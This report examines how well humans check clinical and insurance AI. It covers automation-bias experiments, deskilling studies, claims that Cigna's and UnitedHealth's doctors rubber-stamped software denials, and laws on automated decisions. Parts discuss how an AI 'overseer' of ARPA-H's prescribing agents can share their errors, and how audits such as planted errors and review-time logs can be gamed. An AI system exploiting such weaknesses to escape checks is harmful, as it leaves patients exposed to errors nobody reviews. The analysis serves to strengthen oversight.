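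On 13 January 2026 the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government agency that funds medical research, announced a more ambitious programme called ADVOCATE to develop AI agents for cardiovascular disease. The agents would read patients' records, arrange appointments, and write and modify prescriptions, according to the American Hospital Association (2026). BenefitsPRO's *The Trump administration seeks to authorize generative AI in high-risk clinical care* (2026) adds that they might determine whether a patient is in heart failure. ARPA-H has since chosen the teams and wants to produce the first clinical AI agent authorised by the FDA. It justifies the programme by saying that nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist.

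ADVOCATE would also pay for a second AI system, which ARPA-H calls an "overseer", to monitor the agents once they are in use. Such a system could check far more decisions than doctors can. The overseer adds less protection if it makes the same mistakes as the agents. If both rely on the same outdated medication list, the overseer may approve a dangerous prescription for the same reason the agent wrote it.

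### Why proof is easier for narrow products

Advisory software can reach patients on much weaker evidence than the retinal test, whose maker had to measure its errors before selling it. A US maker whose product meets the four Cures Act criteria does not have to show the FDA how often the product is wrong or how often doctors notice. Hospitals were already using Epic's first sepsis model when outside researchers showed how many cases it missed.

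Regulators treat advisory products more lightly on the assumption that clinicians will catch the software's errors. Autonomous products are in one respect easier to assess, because their performance doesn't depend on how closely reviewers at each clinic check the output. A trial of the software alone therefore gives regulators most of the information they need.

The same approach may not work for broader products. The retinal test answers one question about a defined group of patients, and experts agree on how to establish the right answer. An insulin pump controls one drug and soon measures its effect. Doctronic's software covers about 190 drugs, so a trial of 900 patients for each drug would need 171,000 people, without testing any combinations. An agent that manages heart disease would face many more situations.

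The good record of autonomous products may therefore be due as much to their narrow scope as to the strict evidence requirements. The requirements also favour narrow products, because makers will apply for autonomy only where they can afford to prove that the software works. A company with a broader product has a reason to keep a clinician's approval in the process even if the clinician catches few errors, because the company can then avoid a trial it could not complete.

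Utah is considering ways to assess broader systems. One option in *Healthcare AI*, a state presentation to the medical board, resembles a doctor's licence: an FDA evaluation, then a "digital residency" under state monitoring, then continuing enforcement. Medical schools and licensing boards also test doctors on only a sample of what they will face. But a company can replace its model overnight, and the old version's good record may not carry over to the new one. TechTarget reports that Mello warns of such "scope creep", in which vendors make significant changes to an accepted system with less scrutiny than it first received. A software licence would therefore have to specify which changes require another full review.

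## Whether clinicians catch the software's mistakes

The doctors who reviewed Utah's AI prescriber accepted 91 percent of the renewals it recommended. Nobody knew beforehand which renewals were wrong, so that figure doesn't show what share of the errors the doctors caught. In experiments, researchers know which advice is wrong and can count how often clinicians follow it. The share of errors caught ranges from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent, partly because the studies count different things.

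### Physicians with faulty advice from language models

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians from 21 countries exam-style questions about skin disease. Each physician answered 16 questions alone. After each answer, they saw a language model's answer with the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported the model's answer, and could then change their own answer. The model made enough errors by itself that the researchers did not plant any. The researchers did not mention in the invitation that some of the model's answers were wrong.

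With the model's help, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. When the model was wrong and a physician's first answer was right, the physician kept that answer in 31 of 48 cases, or 65 percent. The published counts imply that in another 44 cases both were wrong, and that the physicians corrected none. So the physicians were right in the end in 31 of the 92 cases in which the model was wrong, a catch rate of 34 percent.

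Much depended on whether the physician thought that at least one citation supported the model's answer:

| Situation | Citation seemed to support the model | No citation did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Citations helped persuade physicians to accept bad advice as well as good. A cited passage can cover the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct. The bottom row is based on only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign convincing citations at random, so the questions that had them may have been harder. Still, the result casts some doubt on the FDA's independent-review criterion, which relies on giving doctors the basis for a recommendation.

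*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, deliberately inserted errors into ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult the recommendations and conventional resources, and about 70 percent used ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with serious errors in three of the six cases.

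Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with faulty advice scored 73.3 percent. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases, and the second group's in 76.1 percent. These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the physicians with faulty advice were right in about 62 percent of the cases where the advice contained a planted error.

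Clinicians would make some of the same mistakes as the software even without seeing its suggestions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured this by running the software in every consultation but hiding its suggestions in some. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, drawn from 40 difficult cases. When the software's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 56 percent of consultations where it was visible and 39 percent where it was hidden.

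The difference of 17 percentage points could be due to chance, and one of the authors is affiliated with the software's maker. But the hidden suggestions are a useful control, because a case that misleads the software may also mislead the doctor. Without such a control, an experiment would count every shared mistake as deference to the machine. The reason a doctor missed an error makes no difference to the patient, but it matters to a regulator, because a reviewer who tends to make the same mistakes as the software is a weak check even without automation bias.

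Reviewing text that is ready to send may be even harder. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, primary care physicians checked AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, according to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

### Earlier experiments on mammograms and chest X-rays

 

The best-known older result comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023). Sánchez (2026) describes the design in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of studies published since 2015 on AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

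| Readers' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced readers misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The figures probably overstate the danger in ordinary screening, because the researchers invented the suggestions and made 30 percent of them wrong, and no real patients were at stake.

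*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a bad model. The researchers gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73 percent accurate. Predictions from a systematically biased model reduced accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the researchers added heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the improvement of about two points could easily be due to chance.

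*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a later review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. The convincing citations in the dermatology study fit that pattern.

Clinicians can also miss a problem because the software didn't flag it. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers detected a median of 71 percent when they worked alone and 39 percent with the AI. The study was small and included unusually many AI errors, but it supports the concern that clinicians may find the absence of a sepsis alert reassuring.

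### Clinicians also ignore correct advice

Clinicians have the opposite problem with drug-safety alerts, which they often override. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies in which clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of alerts. A high override rate is not necessarily bad, because many alerts are irrelevant to the patient. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014), prescribers overrode 53 percent of about 157,000 alerts. Reviewers judged roughly half of the overrides they examined appropriate, including 92 percent of those for allergy alerts but only 12 percent of those for alerts about kidney function.

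Physicians also sometimes gain little from using a model that outperforms them. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those with conventional resources alone. GPT-4 by itself scored 92 percent. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or asked the model poor questions, but the trial did not test either explanation.

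In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), doctors' initial diagnoses differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. Doctors accepted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these cases and were then right 96 percent of the time. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in only 33. In a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16 percent of cases, according to *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025).

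A regulator can't improve safety just by making reviewers more suspicious, because a reviewer who rejects every recommendation catches all the software's errors but also rejects all its correct recommendations.

### What makes errors easier or harder to catch

Whether clinicians catch the software's mistakes probably depends most on whether they have independent information to check it against. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to software when its output is harder to check. Sánchez suggests this may explain why AI has helped more in reading images than in open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can look at the spot the software has marked, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis can take nearly as much reasoning as reaching one. This is plausible, but the trials did not test it.

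Clinicians' trust in a recommendation is not a reliable check on whether it is correct. The 2026 pilot study *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* found that participants, mostly nurses, trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. The paper contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice overall and more on correct than incorrect advice. The dermatologists were specialists judging images in their own field, so they had more to check the advice against.

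Experience makes clinicians more sceptical of the AI, but not always more accurate. In the ear study, professors accepted 66 percent of the recommendations that contradicted them, compared with 84 percent for senior residents and 80 percent for junior residents. Professors were right 42 percent of the time when they rejected the AI's advice, and senior residents 47 percent. The counts imply a figure of only 17 percent for junior residents.

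In the experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25 percent. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent, with or without time pressure. But the experts' estimates were further from the truth under time pressure. The 7 percent is a share of all assessments, including those with correct advice, so it does not mean that the experts caught 93 percent of the AI's errors.

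Many of the dermatologists in Chanda's study abandoned correct answers after seeing the software's, even though they had committed to their own first. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or the second opinion. Neither result settles which order helps doctors catch more of the software's errors, because average performance can improve while doctors still catch few of them.

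There is less evidence about confidence displays. Chanda and colleagues expect confidence scores to affect doctors much as citations do, but did not test this. A score can help only if it tends to be low when the answer is wrong.

The frequency of errors may matter too. Half of the cases in the Pakistani trial contained faulty advice, compared with 30 percent of the test mammograms and about 12 percent of the dermatology answers. Clinicians who see an error only once in several hundred cases may stop checking for them. Comparing these studies can't isolate the effect of error frequency, because they also differ in task, participants and software.

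### Skill after routine use of AI

A reviewer's ability to catch errors could also decline over time. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting polyps. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with colonoscopies done without AI in the three months after, when doctors used it on some days and not on others.

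The share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 percent of 795 procedures to 22.4 percent of 648. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the difference.

Total procedures also rose over the same period, from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London argued in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025) that the heavier workload could explain the lower detection rate. He also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose their skill in three months, and suggested they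 might have changed their habits instead.

The results on days with AI are also hard to interpret. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of procedures on those days, more than on days without AI but less than before its introduction. Either the loss of skill was larger than the software's benefit, or something unrelated to AI had lowered detection on all days. The centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends.

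A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of procedures before using AI and 27.2 percent afterwards. Inexperienced doctors went from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for patient characteristics and other factors.

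The two studies do not necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any effect may fade once doctors stop using the software. The Norwegian study also tested a different product, used a different measure, and was too small to rule out a modest decline.

In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may reasonably shift their attention to other tasks when software reliably takes one over. They want hospitals to preserve the skills that doctors need when the software fails, for example through regular practice without AI. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating. The study measured how doctors work without AI, so it is only indirectly relevant to how often they catch the software's mistakes.

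### Remedies that researchers have tested

Training clinicians is the most common proposal. All the physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed 20 hours of instruction on AI, including how to evaluate its output, and faulty advice still lowered their scores. The training did not solve the problem, and whether it helped is unknown because the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

Warnings have had a small measured effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), about 200 people classified samples with the help of a flawed AI. Of those warned about possible errors, 93 percent later reported noticing some, compared with 81.6 percent of the others. Noticing that the AI is sometimes wrong is much easier than catching a particular mistake, and the result may not carry over to clinicians.

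Explanations may work better if the reader can verify them. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) tested this on chest X-rays, with advice that was plausible but wrong in a quarter of the trials. A reader has to look at the relevant part of an image to catch a mistake there, but can look at it and still agree with the wrong answer.

Chanda and colleagues propose that software should warn doctors when it has found only weak evidence, and indicate whether a source proves the answer or merely covers the same subject. They also suggest requiring an explicit check before a doctor changes an answer. They have not yet tested these ideas, which address the problem they found.

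### A measured catch rate in the expected-harm model

The earlier model of expected harm used a reviewed program that makes 200 errors in 10,000 outputs. At the 34 percent catch rate from the dermatology study, reviewers would stop about 67 of them and 133 would take effect. The unreviewed program in that example made only 50 errors, so reviewers would have to catch more than 75 percent of the 200 for fewer errors to take effect.

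The dermatology study also allows a comparison without invented error rates. Its counts imply these totals for the same 736 decisions:

| Who decides | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 215 |
| The model alone | 92 |
| Physicians who have seen the model's answer | 128 |

The physicians caught 31 of the model's errors but gave a wrong final answer in 67 cases where the model was right. On these questions, accepting all of the model's answers would have produced fewer mistakes than having physicians review them.

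This does not mean that a clinic should remove its doctors. The researchers used only questions for which the software had found enough relevant text, and the physicians could not consult books or colleagues. Errors were also counted equally, however harmful they were. If the 31 errors the physicians caught were much more dangerous than the 67 they added, their review could still have been worthwhile.

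### What laboratory studies cannot show about daily practice

A doctor in a clinic can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, which should make errors easier to catch than when reading a written case. But the doctor may also be tired, interrupted and used to software that is nearly always right. Laboratory studies can't show which of these influences is stronger, or what happens after a year of daily use.

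Clinicians can also behave quite differently in real clinics than in simulations. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) found that clinicians in live pilots seldom used AI-drafted replies and nearly always edited those they did use. They seem more careful than the physicians in the simulation, who missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts, but an edit may only shorten a message or change its tone and leave a medical error in place.

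The strongest evidence from practice concerns patient outcomes. In the Swedish MASAI trial of nearly 106,000 women, which Sánchez summarises, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI. Software and clinicians can therefore work well together, even though wrong suggestions can mislead individual readers.

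The trial did not need to establish how many of the software's errors the radiologists caught, and the overall result could be good even with a low catch rate if the software was accurate enough. Hospitals that plant known errors in routine work to measure the catch rate would need a second safeguard to keep any that clinicians miss from reaching patients.

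## When a doctor's sign-off becomes a formality

In experiments, clinicians miss many of a program's errors even when they read every case. An organisation can also arrange the work so that clinicians barely read the cases, even though its letters still carry a doctor's signature. The best-documented examples come from US health insurers, which decide whether to pay for care that a patient's own doctor has ordered.

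### Cigna's batch denials

In many US states, an insurer can't reject a claim on medical grounds until one of its doctors has reviewed it. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna had its doctors sign rejections without reviewing the claims. They relied on internal documents and interviews with former employees, some of them anonymous.

Cigna's system, PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), checked claims against a list of the tests and treatments the company accepted for particular illnesses. The software marked claims that didn't match for denial, and a medical director signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said 50 denials took ten seconds. The documents show that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

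At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. If a proper review took six minutes, the same denials would take 30,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for nearly 90 doctors. Early that year, three medical directors signed about 264,000 denials in two months.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. It declined to explain further. But Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed the PxDx claims. He defended the system as a cheap way to find claims that Cigna had a right to refuse.

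His defence would be stronger if the policies excluded the procedures, because a doctor's opinion would then add little. But Cigna refused these claims as medically unnecessary, and medical necessity depends on the patient. Nick van Terheyden's doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

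The savings also depended on the lack of review. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials and save $2.4 million a year, or about $135 per denial. Former executives said that processing a denial in the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars, which is more than the denial would save.

### UnitedHealth's predicted length of stay

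PxDx was little more than a lookup table, but nH Predict makes predictions about individual patients. It belongs to naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that manages care for Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans through which many older Americans get their government health benefits. The tool compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient will need, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*.

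Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, writes that UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and that the family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023, alleging that the company had used nH Predict in place of doctors. UnitedHealth Group admits the fractures, the appeals on Lokken's behalf and its refusal to cover his care after the denial in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), but it denies the central allegations.

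The claim that managers pressured staff comes mainly from the news site STAT. According to the Online Journalism Awards, STAT found that naviHealth had set a target of keeping stays overall within 1 percent of the predicted length, and that employees who did not follow the predictions risked being fired. If the average prediction is 17 days, 1 percent is about four hours. Because the target applies to the average, one patient can stay much longer than predicted only if others leave sooner.

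UnitedHealth told STAT that the algorithm was merely a guide. UnitedHealth Group gives a fuller account in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve further care but may not deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that the care is necessary, one of about 122 physicians reviews the case individually and decides without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the predictions to plan discharges and to help set when they check whether a patient still qualifies for coverage.

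Even if that account is accurate, the prediction can affect the outcome. A physician who never sees it may be reviewing a patient's file on day 17 because the software predicted a 17-day stay, and each extra review is another chance to end coverage wrongly.

The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2025). Potter explains that this is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean about 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The other 9,980 denials could be mostly right or mostly wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the appealed denials may not be representative.

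*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, adds some circumstantial evidence. It examined the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers and, according to Axios (2024), found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for prior authorization (approval before care begins) rose each year as the company automated the process. But UnitedHealth says its doctors have never relied on nH Predict to deny prior authorization. The increase could therefore reflect other changes at naviHealth and does not show that predicted stays caused the denials.

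### The lawsuits in late 2026

By September 2026, neither case had produced a ruling on whether the companies' doctors really reviewed the denials. In the UnitedHealth case, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two contract claims that survived depend on whether the company kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

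In its March 2026 *Order*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors. The company must also disclose how its internal AI Review Board oversaw nH Predict, but it may keep the source code secret. The staff records are probably more useful than the code, which can't show whether a nurse risked her job by disagreeing with nH Predict. The order does not settle whether nH Predict decides coverage.

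No court has approved the case as a class action. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request approval and required the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Both dates may move, because the court told the parties in September to propose extensions (*Minute Entry*, 2026). Humana faces a similar suit over the same tool.

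The Cigna case has narrowed too. In March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of it proceed but dismissed the claims for denied benefits, with permission to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). The judge also accepted Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. This makes such systems harder to challenge, because a denial letter signed by a doctor doesn't reveal how the company reached its decision.

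Two named plaintiffs remained in August 2026. The parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) proposed a 29 October deadline for the plaintiffs to request class status, and the existing schedule set the trial for November 2027. Another proposed class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

### How review turns into approval

PxDx made agreement the default. A medical director could accept a whole batch with one click, but would have had to open a file to find a reason to disagree. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in two months, about 40 hours' work at 1.2 seconds each. If reading a file takes six minutes, that is 300 times as long, and reading just one in every hundred of those files would have added 121 hours. A doctor who read files carefully would also have looked slow on the monthly scorecard Cigna sent its medical directors, which showed how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases.

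At naviHealth, the formal rules favour the patient, because a coordinator can approve care alone but has to involve a physician to deny it. The alleged target and threats of dismissal would reverse that incentive, because approving another week of care would hurt the coordinator's record, even though it takes less work than a denial.

Reviewers also seldom learn when they were wrong. Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. If a doctor wrongly approves a claim, the insurer pays at once, but if the doctor wrongly denies it, the patient usually pays and the doctor hears nothing.

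In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people in such positions can take the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

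The idea fits the insurers only partly. Cigna's medical directors had their names on the letters and later in the press, but the patients sued the companies. A doctor who signs thousands of denials without reading them also has more choice than a pilot whose autopilot suddenly disconnects. If the allegations are true, the idea fits naviHealth's coordinators better, because they had to answer to families for decisions they could hardly change.

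### Payment software and device rules

These tools did not need premarket review because insurers use them to decide on payment, not to diagnose or treat patients. The Pulitzer Prizes' finalist citation for STAT's reporting calls the UnitedHealth tool "an unregulated algorithm".

Cigna argues that PxDx denies no one care because it reviews claims after the service. That is true of the test already done, but a patient who has just paid $350 may refuse the next one. Ending payment for a nursing home affects treatment more directly, because the patient is still there. Plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case paid up to $70,000 to continue their care, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, and many patients could not pay.

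UnitedHealth describes nH Predict as a "care support tool" that helps patients and care teams plan. A hospital program that did the same might count as clinical decision support. The insurer's program can have more influence on when rehabilitation ends, but device regulators scrutinize it less because its output is formally about payment.

### What lawmakers require of the reviewer

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Texas, Maryland and Arizona have since passed their own laws. Since 2024, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions on each patient's circumstances. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, explained in February 2024 that an insurer may use an algorithm to predict a length of stay but may not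 end coverage because of the prediction alone.

| Rule | What it requires of the reviewer | Figures it collects about reviews |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | A qualified professional must consider the patient's history and circumstances and the treating doctor's recommendation | None |
| Texas SB 815 | A person must make the denial, with no automated system deciding even part of it | None |
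| Arizona HB 2175 | A medical director must review each denial individually and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation | None |
| Maryland HB 820 | Software may not replace the professional's role | Whether the insurer used AI in denials, alongside existing reports on the outcome of complaints |
| Medicare Advantage rules | A physician or other professional with relevant expertise must review a denial | Share of prior authorization requests approved after appeal, and time to decision |

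None of these rules requires anyone to measure how long reviewers spend on a case or how often they disagree with the software. Medicare's time-to-decision figure measures the time from request to answer, so a doctor who approved everything in 1.2 seconds would improve it.

The figures also combine all types of care, which can hide a problem in one type. Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims* reports that Humana's 2022 denial rate for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) was 16 times its overall rate. The Senate report recommended collecting data for each type of service and auditing insurers whose denials rise sharply, according to AJMC.

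State laws also have limited reach. They don't cover most plans that employers fund themselves, and they generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage, so SB 1120 would not have protected Lokken even in California. Some states already required a real review when Cigna was using PxDx, but finding out what the doctors did was harder. California's rules required a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims, and Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" would struggle to comply with its law.

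A newer federal pilot gives reviewers another reason to agree with a refusal. Since January 2026, the WISeR programme has used private companies and their AI to screen requests for certain traditional Medicare services in six states. A licensed clinician must review a request before a company can refuse it, but the companies earn a share of the spending they prevent.

### What a regulator could look for

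Regulators could require insurers to log how reviewers handle cases, and test the reviewers directly. Companies could manipulate any of these measures.

| Measure | Sign of rubber-stamping | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent in the patient's file | A few seconds per case | Keep files open in the background, or delay the approval button |
| Disagreement with the software | Almost none, although independent doctors find errors | Ask reviewers for a quota of disagreements on cheap claims |
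| Reversals on appeal | Patients win most appeals | Make appeals harder, or pay strong claims before a ruling |
| Gap between predicted and actual end of coverage | Coverage ends on the predicted day more often than recovery explains | End coverage a day or two earlier or later, or revise the prediction |
| Planted errors | Reviewers approve most of them | Learn to recognise the test cases and warn reviewers |
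| Targets and disciplinary records | Pay or jobs depend on following the software | Apply the pressure orally |

Review time is better evidence of a bad review than of a good one, because nobody can assess a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but a doctor can keep one open for six minutes without thinking about what it says.

Appeals cover too few denials to give a reliable error rate. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023. Potter reports that patients appealed about 12 percent of these denials and won more than 80 percent of the appeals. Appeals therefore overturned roughly one denial in ten, but no independent reviewer checked the roughly 88 percent that patients didn't appeal.

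A regulator could fill that gap by having independent doctors examine a random sample of the software's proposed denials. Suppose they find that 120 of 1,000 proposed denials are wrong, and the company's own doctors had rejected only 10. Even if all 10 were among the wrong ones, the company's doctors would have caught only about 8 percent of the errors. The independent doctors would need records from the patient's own clinic, because an insurer could otherwise give them the same incomplete file that misled its own doctors.

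Predictions of length of stay need a different test, since coverage may end near the predicted day just because the prediction is accurate. The insurer could hide the prediction from staff in a random share of cases and schedule those reviews without it. If those patients' coverage lasts longer on average, the prediction is shortening stays, whatever reasons doctors give in their denials. The comparison could still understate the prediction's influence, because coordinators who have used the tool for years may be able to guess its predictions.

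## The same test in laws on automated decisions

Like state laws on insurance denials, broader laws on automated decisions base an organisation's duties on how far a machine determines the outcome. These laws apply to loans, jobs, housing and public benefits. Someone rejected by a program may have a right to an explanation or to a new decision by a person. Under some of these laws, they lose that right if an employee took a real part in the original decision.

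### Six wordings of the threshold

Many of these laws are modelled on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

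Britain kept this rule when it left the EU and has since rewritten it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* allows most solely automated decisions, defined as those with "no meaningful human involvement", but requires safeguards. In the United States, New York City, California, Colorado and the federal government each word the test differently.

| Rule | Words that trigger the duties | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
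|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | "based solely on automated processing" | No such decision unless an exception applies, and usually a right to human intervention | In force since May 2018 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | "no meaningful human involvement" | Inform the person, hear their view, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the decision | Fully in force since 5 February 2026 |
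| California privacy rules | Technology that replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decision-making | Notice before use, access to information and, in many cases, a right to opt out | In force since January 2026, but these duties start in January 2027 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions | A yearly independent bias audit, a published summary and notice to applicants | In force, with enforcement since July 2023 |
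| Colorado SB 26-189 | "materially influence" a consequential decision | Transparency, documentation and consumer rights | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
| US federal memorandum M-25-21 | Output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action | Testing before use, impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and appeals | In force; agencies had until April 2026 to comply |

Each rule's wording is a poor guide to how much it covers. California's rules define "substantially replace", which sounds broader than "solely", as using a program's output to decide without human involvement. A business avoids the duties if an employee knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered software whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, but California's privacy agency removed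 that part before adopting the rules.

The federal test is broader. Under the White House budget office's 2025 memorandum, an output can count as the principal basis for a decision with or without human oversight, so an agency can't escape the duties just by adding a reviewer.

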